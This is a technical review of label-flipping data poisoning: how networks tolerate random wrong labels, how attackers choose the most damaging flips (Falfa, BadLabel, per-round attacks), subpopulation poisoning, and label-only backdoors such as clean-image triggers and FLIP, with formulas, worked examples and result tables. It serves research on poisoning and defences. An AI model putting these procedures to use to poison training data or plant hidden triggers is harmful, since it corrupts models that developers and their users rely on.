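The best-known demonstration of tolerance to wrong labels is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017). They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. On MNIST, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still classified 91% of test images correctly. Some random labels are right by chance, so about 11% of all the labels were correct, just above the 10% at which the majority rule fails for ten classes. With 10 random labels per correct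 one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with 5 per correct one, the true class was among the network's top five predictions about 70% of the time.

Rolnick and colleagues explain why networks tolerate random label noise by pointing to how gradients cancel. Each training step averages the gradients from a batch of examples. Gradients from randomly labelled examples push the network towards all classes equally, so they largely cancel, while those from correctly labelled examples reinforce each other. Larger batches improved the cancellation and made the networks more robust. The gradients do not cancel when an attacker flips labels to one wrong class, and the researchers expressly excluded adversaries from their study.

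The experiments by Rolnick and colleagues also differ from label poisoning because they added wrong labels without removing correct ones. A label flip does both, and the researchers found that losing correct examples hurts more than gaining wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random labels outnumbered them 10 to 1, and about 10,000 at 50 to 1. Rare classes may have too few examples to meet such a requirement.

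Later work supports the view that untargeted label flips are a poor way to do general damage. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) judged that attacks that use only the training data, such as label flipping, are weak and often fail against deep networks.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, published in November 2026, Baygorrea and Gomes went beyond the limit of the majority rule by replacing every MNIST training label with a random wrong one. A small network trained this way scored 0.5% on the test set, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The correct label was the only one that never appeared with a given digit, so the network learned to avoid it. To score so low, the network must have retained a good deal of information about which digit was which.

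Many developers now take a model already trained on a large general dataset and train it further on a smaller labelled one, which is called fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels flipped. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on correctly labelled test reviews.

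| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With two classes, the majority rule puts the limit at 50% wrong labels. All three models lost less than four points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong. The losses at 40% show how much accuracy can fall before the limit when the dataset is finite, and Qwen2 did not do much better than guessing. Adding typing errors to the same shares of reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point.

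Some of the figures look unstable. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, and on a question-answering task it did much worse at 30% than at 40%. Differences of a few points between models may therefore be due to chance. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the results may not carry over to the largest current ones.

Wrong labels can harm fine-tuning more than these results suggest. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to CIFAR-10 by prompt tuning, which trains a short input and leaves the model unchanged. With 20% of labels wrong, accuracy was 74.0% with ordinary cross-entropy training and 84.7% with a method designed to tolerate wrong labels. The paper doesn't report a matching figure for correct labels, but the gap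 suggests that the wrong ones lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by at least ten points, which is a large loss for ten classes at an error rate so far below 90%.

*Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS* (Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani, 2023) seems at first to contradict the majority rule. The researchers trained neural networks to detect intrusions from 76 measurements of each connection. One of their two datasets, CIC-IDS2017, has 15 classes, one for harmless traffic and 14 for types of attack. They picked between 10% and 70% of the labels in each class at random and changed them to other classes. Average accuracy on this dataset fell from 98.1% with no labels flipped to 29.3% with 70% flipped. With random flips among 15 classes, the majority rule would predict little damage when fewer than 93% of the labels are flipped.

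At every level of flipping, accuracy is suspiciously close to the original accuracy multiplied by the share of labels left unflipped. For the dataset with 20% attack traffic, the original accuracy was 97.66%. With 10% of labels flipped, multiplying by 0.9 gives 87.9%, and the study reports 88.1%. With 70% flipped, the same calculation gives 29.3%, and the study reports 29.2%.

This pattern would appear if the researchers had also flipped the test labels and the network had still given the true answers. The paper does not state that the test labels stayed correct. A network that had memorised every training label could produce a similar pattern, but this one had only about 89,000 parameters, too few to memorise hundreds of thousands of arbitrary labels. The study is therefore weak evidence that random flips ruin intrusion detectors.

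Flipped test labels would also explain why recall, averaged over the classes, fell from 88% to 38% when only 10% of the labels changed. CIC-IDS2017 contains about 2.3 million harmless connections and just 11 examples of Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory. If 10% of the harmless connections received random attack labels, about 16,000 would be labeled "Heartbleed". In a test set with the same errors, a perfect detector would appear to miss nearly every Heartbleed attack. In training, those false labels would be scattered among harmless traffic and might do little damage. An attacker who wanted to hide Heartbleed would do better to flip six of the 11 real examples, about two labels per million.

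## How attackers choose the most damaging labels

Most randomly flipped labels do little harm, because correct labels on similar examples outweigh them. An attacker who can see the training data can search for more harmful flips. Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) compared random and chosen flips on ten small datasets in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered a neural network's accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, while flipping a chosen 10% lowered it by 7.6 points.

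### One problem inside another

The attacker starts with the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, and picks a new list of labels z₁, …, zₙ. The victim then trains on the new list. To do as much general damage as possible, the attacker has to

choose z to maximise L_test(θ̂(z)), subject to Σ 1[zᵢ ≠ yᵢ] ≤ B,

where θ̂(z) is the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ).

B is the poisoning budget, and the sum beside it counts the changed labels. θ̂(z) is the set of parameters the victim gets by training on z, and L_test is the resulting network's average loss on correctly labelled test examples. The second line is ordinary training, and it sits inside the first because the attacker can't evaluate a list of labels without knowing what network it produces. Researchers call this bilevel optimisation.

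The attacker rarely has the victim's test set and needs a substitute. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) gives the attacker a separate validation set from the same source, plus perfect knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm. The paper describes this as unrealistic but justifies it as a worst case. Chang and colleagues use the training data instead, assuming that the test data are much the same. Attackers can also replace the test loss with another measure of harm, such as the profit a trading model loses.

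### Why nobody can solve it exactly

There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to pick 100 labels out of 10,000, and the attacker would have to train a network on each resulting dataset to be sure of finding the most damaging set.

Scoring the flips one at a time would be much quicker, but their effects don't simply add up. If 100 fraudulent payments look alike, flipping one label changes no decision, but flipping 51 may change all 100. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers a special case in which each flip shifts the gap between two classes' scores by a fixed amount, whatever the other labels are, so the effects do add up. Taking the largest shifts first until the gap closes then gives the smallest set of flips that changes a prediction. In an ordinary deep network, a flip also changes the features the network learns, which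 changes the effect of every other flip.

Even simple models can be hard to attack optimally. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that, for a linear classifier, deciding whether fewer than a given number of label flips can change one chosen prediction is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The proof converts the vertex cover problem, which is to pick the fewest towns on a map so that every road has a chosen town on at least one end, into a set of training labels. A fast way to find the flips would therefore solve that problem too. The theorem doesn't cover attacks on overall accuracy, but I expect those to be no easier for a deep network.

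A label is either flipped or not, so attackers can't change it a little at a time and follow the slope of the test loss, as they can with inputs. Even with inputs, this approach can be slow and can settle on weak attacks, according to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022).

### Flips chosen with the help of a clean model

Early attacks trained a model on the correct labels and used it to judge possible flips. In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov compared random and chosen flips in attacks on support vector machines. Goldblum and colleagues note that the chosen flips did damage even when the training method was designed to resist errors. ALFA, introduced a year later, looks for labels that have a high loss under a clean model but that a newly trained model can fit. It alternates between choosing labels and retraining until the chosen labels stop changing.

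Falfa, the method of Chang and colleagues, applies this idea to neural networks. The attacker needs the training data, the network's design and a budget, and first trains a clean network. Let sᵢ be the score that the clean network gives example i before turning it into a probability, and s′ᵢ the score from a network trained on the poisoned labels. With two classes, the part of the cross-entropy loss that depends on the label is −zᵢ times the score. Subtracting the clean network's loss from the poisoned network's therefore leaves the attacker with a short sum to minimise:

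Σ (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) zᵢ.

Suppose a fraudulent payment scores 3 on the clean network and 1 on the poisoned one. Changing its label from 1 to 0 lowers the sum by 2. If the two scores were nearly equal, changing the label would barely affect the sum. Falfa therefore favours examples that the poisoned network already scores closer to the wrong answer than the clean network does.

The procedure begins with random flips, since without them the two networks would be identical and every term would be zero. It trains a network on these labels, computes the scores, and picks a new set of flips within the budget. It repeats these steps until the labels stop changing, which took about two rounds on average. Chang and colleagues pick the flips by linear programming, a standard method for minimising sums of this kind. With only one budget, ranking the flips by how much they lower the sum and taking the best would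 give the same answer.

ALFA, run on a support vector machine, did about as much damage as Falfa but was slower, taking 406 seconds on the slowest dataset against Falfa's 22. The advantage of choosing which labels to flip also varied a lot. On Phoneme, a set of speech sounds, random flips lowered the network's accuracy by 3.5 points and Falfa lowered it by 11.6. On Yeast, where the clean models were right only 66% of the time, Falfa lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with a standard deviation of 4.6, which is hard to tell from no effect. None of the ten training sets had more than 1,600 examples, so the results are weak evidence about networks trained on millions of payments.

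The choice of flips also affects how easily the victim can notice the attack. As the share of random flips grew, accuracy fell on both the training labels and the test set. Under Falfa, training accuracy could stay high while test accuracy dropped, and on Yeast training accuracy rose. A bank that checked only its model's training accuracy might conclude that the task was easy.

Attackers can also use influence estimates, which approximate how much the loss on a test example would change if one training label were different, without retraining for every candidate. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses these estimates to rank label flips for changing single predictions, and keeps the calculation manageable by freezing all but the top layer of an image network. The paper describes its attacks as straightforward and likely open to considerable improvement.

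### Choosing the wrong class as well as the example

With more than two classes, the attacker has to pick a wrong class for each example. Lu and colleagues say that the best choice is unclear for deep networks and suggest the class with the largest training loss. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) builds on much the same idea but averages the loss over a whole training run.

Their attack takes a correctly labelled dataset and the share of labels to flip. It sets up a table with a row for each example and a column for each class, with 1 in the column of the true class and 0 elsewhere. It then trains a network on the correct labels for 120 passes through the data. In every pass it adds

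α × ln pⱼ

to the entry for class j and rescales the table. Here pⱼ is the probability the network gives that class, and α is a small step size, 0.1 in the experiments. Since ln pⱼ is close to zero for a likely class and strongly negative for an unlikely one, classes that the network keeps finding implausible sink to the bottom. At the end, the attack sorts the examples by their lowest entry and gives those at the front of the list the class that entry belongs to. Unlike Falfa, it never trains on the poisoned labels to see what they do.

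The flipped examples tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes and close to one another, so they form clusters with the same wrong label. Under the local majority rule, this pattern should do the most harm. Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, but with 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped this way, the network fitted the wrong labels first.

When 40% of labels were flipped at random, an ordinary network's accuracy peaked at 79.9%, then fell to 64.8% by the end of training as it memorised the errors. With the same number of BadLabel flips, accuracy peaked at only 58.8% and ended at 55.7%. Stopping training at the peak would save 15 points with random flips but only 3 with BadLabel. Much of BadLabel's advantage over random flips therefore comes from making early stopping less effective.

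Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, choose nearly the opposite examples. They argue that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot and that support vector machines tolerate such outliers. Their attack flips the labels of support vectors, the training points that fix the boundary's position. It ranks them by the weight the machine gives each one, then flips a random selection from the top of the list. The two views may be compatible, because a few distant errors are outliers, while BadLabel flips at least a fifth of the dataset, enough to create clusters that a deep network learns as if they were genuine. Bal and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on film reviews in which the most influential examples had flipped labels, and its accuracy fell further as more labels were flipped.

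### Choosing new flips in every round

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi choose which labels to flip one training step at a time, so they don't have to predict the whole training run. At each step, the attacker has access to the labels of a share k of the examples and may flip at most a fraction b of those labels.

The method is easiest to follow for logistic regression, a model with a single layer. Each example contributes (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ to the gradient, so a label changes the next step only through its product with the input. Let Δ be the direction in which honest labels would move the parameters. For each example in the pool, the attacker computes

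aᵢ = Δ · xᵢ,

which measures how far the input points in that direction. When aᵢ is positive, the label 1 helps training along and the attacker prefers 0. When aᵢ is negative, the attacker prefers 1. A flip to the preferred label sets training back in proportion to the size of aᵢ.

Suppose each payment is described by two numbers and Δ = (2, −1). A fraudulent payment with x = (3, 1) has a = Δ · x = 5, so relabelling it "legitimate" gains the attacker 5. Relabelling a second fraudulent payment, with x = (1, 1), would gain only 1. A legitimate payment with x = (0, 4) has a = −4, so relabelling it "fraud" gains 4. An attacker who can flip two labels should choose the first and third payments. With more than two classes, the attacker finds the most harmful label for each example in the same way, then ranks the examples by gain.

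El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that, if the server averages what participants send, no other choice within the budget would turn that step further from the honest direction. The proof covers only one step. Making each step as harmful as possible may not produce the worst final model, and they leave the search for the best overall attack to future work. An attacker who must choose all the labels before training could instead try to make the whole run follow a planned path. This technique, called trajectory matching, has mostly been used to plant backdoors. For preference labels, which record which of two answers a person liked better, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) looks for label flips whose combined effect on the gradient matches a target.

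An early version of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's paper reports that, in a two-class test, changing 0.1% of the labels in each pass cut accuracy by about 6%, and that changing up to 25% could reduce the model to guessing. The first result is less alarming than it sounds because, with new flips in each of 200 passes, the attack could affect up to 20% of the examples over the whole run.

In later experiments on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, chosen label flips generally did more damage than random ones. The images were all scaled to the same overall magnitude. Without that scaling, examples with large values can dominate the ranking, and the advantage over random flips may shrink.

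The researchers also compared label flips with Little-is-Enough, an attack that has far more freedom. Its dishonest participants ignore the data and send false gradients, shifted just far enough from the honest average to slow or reverse training. As a defence, the server either took the median of the submitted values or discarded the highest and lowest 10% before averaging. Under both defences, chosen label flips did nearly as much damage as the false gradients, while random flips did less. One reason may be that gradients computed from poisoned labels resemble honest ones. On scaled data, their average size was within 3% of that of the honest gradients.

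The comparison slightly favours the label attacker, because it matches the share of wrong labels to the share of dishonest participants. To make 20% of the labels wrong by flipping half of those within reach, the label attacker needs access to 40% of the examples, while the other attack needs only 20% of the participants.

Reaching more labels seems to do more damage than flipping more of those within reach only for some models. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) tested seven types of model with simple flips and kept the overall share of wrong labels fixed. Some models did worse when many participants each flipped a few labels, and others when a few participants each flipped many.

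### Random and chosen flips side by side

The table gives final accuracy for BadLabel but accuracy lost for the other attacks. DivideMix is a training method designed to separate wrong labels from correct ones.

| Attack | Dataset | Model | Share flipped | Random flips | Chosen flips | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falfa | Ten tabular datasets, average | Network with two hidden layers | 10% | 1.0 point lost | 7.6 points lost | Training data and network design |
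| BadLabel | CIFAR-10 | 18-layer image network | 20% | 82.6% | 75.3% | Training data and network design |
| BadLabel | CIFAR-10 | 18-layer image network | 40% | 64.8% | 55.7% | Training data and network design |
| BadLabel | CIFAR-100 | 18-layer image network | 40% | 46.3% | 34.9% | Training data and network design |
| BadLabel | CIFAR-10 | 18-layer image network with DivideMix | 40% | 94.7% | 57.7% | Training data and network design, but not the training method |
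| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, early version | Two-class image task | Logistic regression | 0.1% per round | Not run | About 6% lost | Parameters in every round |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression and a two-layer network | 5% to 45% per round | Smaller loss | Larger loss | Parameters in every round |

The two-class result has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from choosing the flips well. The rows are also hard to compare because the attackers have different powers. Only the last two can respond to the model as it learns.

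In these rows, BadLabel's advantage over random flips is 7 to 11 points on an ordinary network, which is moderate for such large budgets, and 37 points against DivideMix. DivideMix is built to filter out random errors, so random flips do it little damage, and the 37-point gap reflects the defence as much as the attack.

### Attacking a model the attacker has not seen

An attacker who doesn't have the victim's model can compute label flips on a surrogate model and hope they also damage the victim's. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes this as the most studied approach for attackers with limited knowledge.

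The best evidence that choosing which labels to flip works against deep networks comes from BadLabel. Zhang, Song and colleagues computed the flips once, on a network trained in the ordinary way, then used them against 11 training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, the methods ended between 74.8% and 96.9% accuracy. With BadLabel flips, they ended between 44.1% and 64.2%. The results at 20% were less consistent. One method, ProMix, still reached 94.6% on CIFAR-10, and another, RoG, did slightly better on CIFAR-100 with BadLabel flips than with random ones.

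The main comparison used the same network design for the surrogate and the victims, so it mostly shows that the flips still do damage when the training method changes. The attacker also had the victim's complete training set. A crowd worker who sees only a few thousand examples would have to build a surrogate from those, and that surrogate could rank the flips much less accurately.

Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2017 attack that worked against several kinds of linear classifier without access to the victim's model. Bal and colleagues suggest that an outsider could fit a support vector machine to whatever data are available and flip the labels of the points that most influence it.

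Even when flips chosen against one model also harm another, the amount of damage depends on the victim's model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested label flips on MNIST without searching for the most damaging ones. With 20% of labels flipped, logistic regression lost 7.1 points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. An attacker who tuned flips on logistic regression could therefore badly overestimate their effect on a random forest.

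Some newer models avoid the training step that makes the attacker's problem so hard. A tabular foundation model is already trained, and its user supplies labelled rows along with each new case to classify. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) flips labels in those rows, marking malicious examples as benign, and measures accuracy as the share of flipped labels rises. Because the model's parameters stay fixed, an attacker with a copy of the model and the rows could test each set of flips with one run of the model instead of a full round of training. There would still be far too many combinations to try them all.

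## Causing chosen errors and hidden triggers by changing labels alone

An attacker needs far fewer wrong labels to make a model misclassify chosen inputs than to damage its performance overall, because most of the training set has little influence on any one prediction.

### Errors on one input or one group

Suppose a lender trains a network on 50,000 past loans, 30 of which closely resemble an application that an attacker is about to submit, and the network predicts the majority label among similar loans. Of those 30 borrowers, 24 defaulted and six repaid, so the network predicts that the applicant will default. If the attacker relabels ten of the defaults as "repaid", 16 of the 30 loans now have that label, and the lender grants the loan. The attacker has changed 0.02% of the training labels. Accuracy on clean data barely changes, because few other applicants resemble this one. *Label Poisoning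 is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes attacks of this sort as straightforward.

The same method works on a group of inputs, such as gift card purchases from one merchant. *Fragile Giants* (2024) calls this subpopulation poisoning and places it between attacks that damage the model generally and attacks on inputs known in advance. The attacker knows only what kind of payment to expect and wants the model to misclassify only that kind. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) traces the idea to a paper that Jagielski, Hand and Oprea presented at a 2019 workshop on AI in financial services.

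A longer paper with the same title, *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), explains the procedure. The attacker writes a filter, a rule that decides whether an example belongs to the group. They collect examples that pass the filter, give them all the same wrong label and add them to the training set. If the group has m genuine examples, the attacker adds αm false ones, so the number added depends on the size of the group, not the dataset.

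Flipping labels takes fewer changes than adding mislabeled examples to make the same share of a group's labels wrong. In a group of 1,000, an attacker who flips 500 labels makes half of them wrong. Adding 500 mislabeled examples makes a third wrong (500 of 1,500), and reaching half takes 1,000. In general, if α is the number of flips or additions divided by the group's original size, the wrong share is α with flips and α/(1 + α) with additions.

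The number of errors outside the targeted group depends on the filter. If the group is easy to separate from other inputs, the network learns the false label for the group and still classifies other inputs correctly, as it did with the mislabelled clusters of digits in the experiment by Drory and colleagues. If the group overlaps with others, correct labels on neighbouring examples weaken the attack, and some errors affect inputs outside the group. *Fragile Giants* describes one way to find a separable group, which is to cluster the examples by their internal representations, the numbers that a network's layers compute from each input.

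A group attack affects everyone in the group, which can expose it. A bank that misses all gift card fraud at one merchant will probably notice the losses, including those caused by fraudsters uninvolved in the attack. A model with a backdoor makes the error only when the trigger is present.

### Why backdoors seemed to need altered inputs

In a conventional attack such as BadNets, enough training images pair a patch with the attacker's chosen class for the network to link the two. If the images stay clean, none contains the patch, so the network seems to have nothing to link to the false labels. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), researchers widely believed that a backdoor without altered images was impossible. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes two main families of backdoor, dirty-label and clean-label. Both alter images,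 but only dirty-label attacks also change the labels.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, chose a trigger that the training images already contained. They studied multi-label classification, in which a model lists everything it finds in a picture. Their trigger was a combination of ordinary objects, such as a person, a car and a traffic light in one scene. The attacker finds every training image with that combination and edits its labels. Deleting "traffic light" teaches the model to overlook traffic lights in such scenes. Adding "truck" teaches it to report a truck that isn't there, and replacing "car" with "truck" teaches it to report cars as trucks.

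The attacker can't add images, so the number they can mislabel depends on how many existing images contain the trigger combination of objects. Short combinations worked better than long ones. When the trigger consists of six objects, many other images contain four or five of them and keep their correct labels, which trains the model to give the right answer.

On two versions of Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Chen and colleagues used a person and a car as the trigger and relabelled 5% of the images. On the larger COCO collection, they used a person, a car and a traffic light and relabelled 1.5%. The poisoned models failed to label the target object in 85% to 96% of the triggered test images that a clean model had labelled correctly. Mean average precision, a measure of accuracy averaged over all categories, fell by at most 1.5 points.

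That average hides a large loss in the class under attack. Xu, Yang and colleagues repeated the attack on Pascal VOC in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (AAAI 2026), and average precision for the attacked class dropped by about 20 points. A developer who tested each class separately would see this drop.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that this is not a traditional backdoor, because the attacker can't add the trigger to an existing image with a small change and must instead find or stage a scene containing the right objects. The objection seems fair. The model also fails on every ordinary picture of a person, a car and a traffic light, so the attack is close to subpopulation poisoning, with the subpopulation defined by what the picture contains.

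### FLIP: imitating a backdoored network

Jha and colleagues designed an attack called FLIP ("Flipping Labels to Inject Poison") to plant a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the training images. Training examples change a network only through the gradients they produce, so if false labels on clean images move the parameters in the same way as images with the trigger would, the network should end up with the same backdoor.

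In the main test, the attacker wanted a network trained on CIFAR-10 to classify trucks as deer whenever a trigger was present. The trigger was a sinusoidal pattern of faint stripes across the whole picture that changed each pixel by at most 6 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack has three steps.

**1. The attacker trains a conventionally backdoored network.** They take the 50,000 correct training examples and add a striped copy of each of the 5,000 trucks, labelled "deer". They train a network, called an expert, on this set and save its parameters at intervals during the first 20 passes through the data. The victim never receives the expert, which the attacker uses only as a pattern to imitate.

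**2. Find soft labels that reproduce its training steps.** A soft label is a set of probabilities, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. The attacker picks a saved point θₖ from the expert's training and takes two separate gradient steps from it. The first uses a batch that includes striped trucks and leads to θₖ₊₁. The second uses the clean versions of the same images, with the soft labels, and leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker then adjusts the soft labels to reduce

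‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².

The numerator is the squared distance between the two end points, and the denominator is the squared length of the expert's step. Suppose a network has two parameters. The expert's step moves them by (3, 4), and the step with soft labels moves them by (3, 1). The end points differ by (0, 3), so the loss is 9/25 = 0.36. A perfect match gives 0, and labels that leave the parameters where they were give 1. Dividing by the squared length of the expert's step keeps the early steps, which are much larger, from dominating the result.

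This loss covers only one training step at a time, so the attacker doesn't have to solve the nested problem of predicting a whole training run. If the loss were zero at every step, training on the clean images with the soft labels would reproduce the expert exactly. In practice the match is imperfect, and the victim's network drifts away from the expert's training trajectory.

**3. Round the strongest soft labels to flips.** Someone who labels images for a company usually has to choose a single class for each one. For each image, the attacker takes the highest score among the wrong classes and subtracts the score of the correct class. The attacker then gives the images with the largest differences their highest-scoring wrong label, up to the poisoning budget, and leaves the rest correctly labeled.

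An attacker can imitate a trigger using labels alone because each label affects its image's contribution to the gradient through the difference p − y. By choosing labels across a batch, the attacker can make the combined gradient of many clean images resemble the gradient from images of striped trucks.

Flipping the labels of images that look like the trigger is much less effective than FLIP. When Jha and colleagues flipped the 1,500 labels whose images best matched the stripes pixel by pixel, the trigger success rate was 32.0%. Relabelling 1,500 randomly chosen trucks as deer gave 23.0%, and FLIP gave 99.8%.

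The flips nevertheless fall mostly where one would expect. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reports that, of the 1,500 flipped images the FLIP researchers released, 1,297 were trucks and 1,209 carried the label "deer", although the third step requires neither. The attack therefore relabels about a quarter of all the trucks.

### Where FLIP works and where it fails

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, a small image network, 300 label flips gave a trigger success rate of 54.9%, 500 gave 87.2% and 1,000 gave 99.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% with no flips to 90.7% with 1,000 flips, which is 2% of the labels. The table shows the trigger success rate in per cent for this and other combinations.

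| Dataset | Network | Trigger | 300 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Stripes | 54.9 | 87.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Small patch in each corner | 95.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Three altered pixels | 6.0 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Stripes | 32.2 | 49.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | Stripes | 9.2 | 21.4 | 48.0 | 69.5 |
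| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | Stripes | 24.7 | 45.4 | 82.2 | 95.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Stripes | 31.6 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 57.0 |

A high trigger success rate does not prove that a network has a backdoor, since a network that mistook every truck for a deer, with or without the trigger, would score 100%. Something like this happened when Jha and colleagues relabelled all 5,000 trucks as deer without using FLIP. The trigger success rate was 94.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.0%, about the drop expected if a network failed on one class in ten. With 1,000 FLIP labels, the trigger success rate was 99.4% and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points, or 170 of the 10,000 test images. Even if all 170 were trucks, the network still recognised most trucks without stripes, so the stripes must cause most of the trigger successes. A class-by-class test would still reveal a loss of up to 17 points on trucks.

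The choice of trigger affected the results most. With three altered pixels, 1,000 flipped labels gave only 21.2%, and Jha and colleagues conclude that such a trigger is hard to plant with labels alone. One likely reason is that many photographs contain slightly stripe-like textures that the attacker can combine, whereas few share anything at three isolated points.

The type of network also matters. On VGG-19, which has about 144 million parameters compared with ResNet-32's half a million, 1,000 label flips gave 48.0%. This difference can't be attributed to size alone, because the researchers did not test networks that differed only in size.

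On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, increasing the number of flipped labels from 500 to 1,500 raised the trigger success rate only from 56.0% to 57.0%. For 1,000 flips, the paper gives 56.0% in one table and 51.8% in another. The attacker wanted tarantulas classified as alligators, and may have run out of tarantula images to relabel because the training set has only 500 images of each class.

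The hardest test is probably the closest to current practice. The attacker computed labels with a ResNet-32, and the victim used them to train only the last layer of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. With 1,500 flipped labels, the trigger worked 40.2% of the time, or 30.7% when the attacker used VGG-19 instead. A frozen network can't learn new features from false labels, which limits the attack's effect. But a trigger that fails more often than not can still be useful to an attacker who can easily try again.

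*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reproduces the central result in another laboratory, with a trigger success rate of 99.7% for striped trucks using 1,500 label flips. With new sets of labels for three other pairs of classes, the trigger made the network classify cars as trucks 99.4% of the time, dogs as cats 94.7% and cats as dogs 94.4%. A clean network already classifies 6.1% of striped dogs as cats, so a little of the dog-to-cat success is ordinary confusion.

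The patch trigger result did not reproduce. The trigger reached 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original paper. The comparison is unfair to FLIP because the new experiment put the patch in one corner, while Jha and colleagues put it in all four so that it would survive random cropping. But the gap suggests that a label-only backdoor can depend heavily on details of the trigger.

### What the attacker has to know about the data

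FLIP assumes an attacker who can see the training images, and the attack weakens quickly as the attacker sees fewer of them. With 1,500 flipped labels, the trigger success rate was 98.5% when the attacker knew 80% of the images, 92.4% at 60%, 74.1% at 40% and 21.8% at 20%. A labelling company that handles the whole dataset could therefore carry out the attack, but a single crowd worker almost certainly could not. The attack needs little computing power, since Jha and colleagues estimate that producing one expert and one set of labels takes under an hour on a single graphics processor.

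Researchers disagree about how much an attacker must know about the victim's network. Jha and colleagues found that labels computed on ResNet-32 with their attack, FLIP, achieved 98.0% success against ResNet-18, higher than labels computed on ResNet-18 itself, but only 63.0% against VGG-19. Xu and colleagues call FLIP highly sensitive to the network's design. Across six datasets, they found that existing label-only attacks often exceeded 50% success only when clean accuracy fell by more than eight points.

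The results disagree partly because Xu and colleagues required the trigger to work on images of every class, not just trucks. In the original paper, the same requirement lowered FLIP's trigger success rate from 87.2% to 58.1% with 500 flips, but only from 99.4% to 88.9% with 1,000. Xu and colleagues also used different networks and compared FLIP with their own attack.

### Poisoned teachers

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" network on images the developer controls and the soft labels that a larger "teacher" network produces for them.

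Several researchers had considered distillation a defence against backdoors, and it does work against ordinary ones. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher on striped images, which gave it a trigger success rate of 99.9%, and then trained a student on the teacher's outputs for clean images. The student had a clean accuracy of 94.4% but a trigger success rate of only 0.2%. The teacher's outputs for clean images contained too little trace of the backdoor for the student to learn it.

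The researchers then gave a student the soft labels from FLIP's second step, without rounding them. This variant, softFLIP, mixes each optimised label with the correct one:

final label = α × correct label + (1 − α) × optimised label.

A larger α makes the labels more accurate and the backdoor weaker. For ResNet-18 with the striped trigger, the results were as follows.

| Weight on the correct label (α) | Clean accuracy | Trigger success rate |
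|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.6 | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.8 | 93.7% | 86.1% |
| 0.9 | 93.9% | 33.6% |

SoftFLIP adjusts the labels of all the images slightly instead of changing a few completely. This raised the trigger success rate to 86.1%, from 49.0% for FLIP with 500 flips, at about the same clean accuracy (93.6%). The three-pixel trigger remained difficult, working only 44.5% of the time on ResNet-32 even with α at 0.

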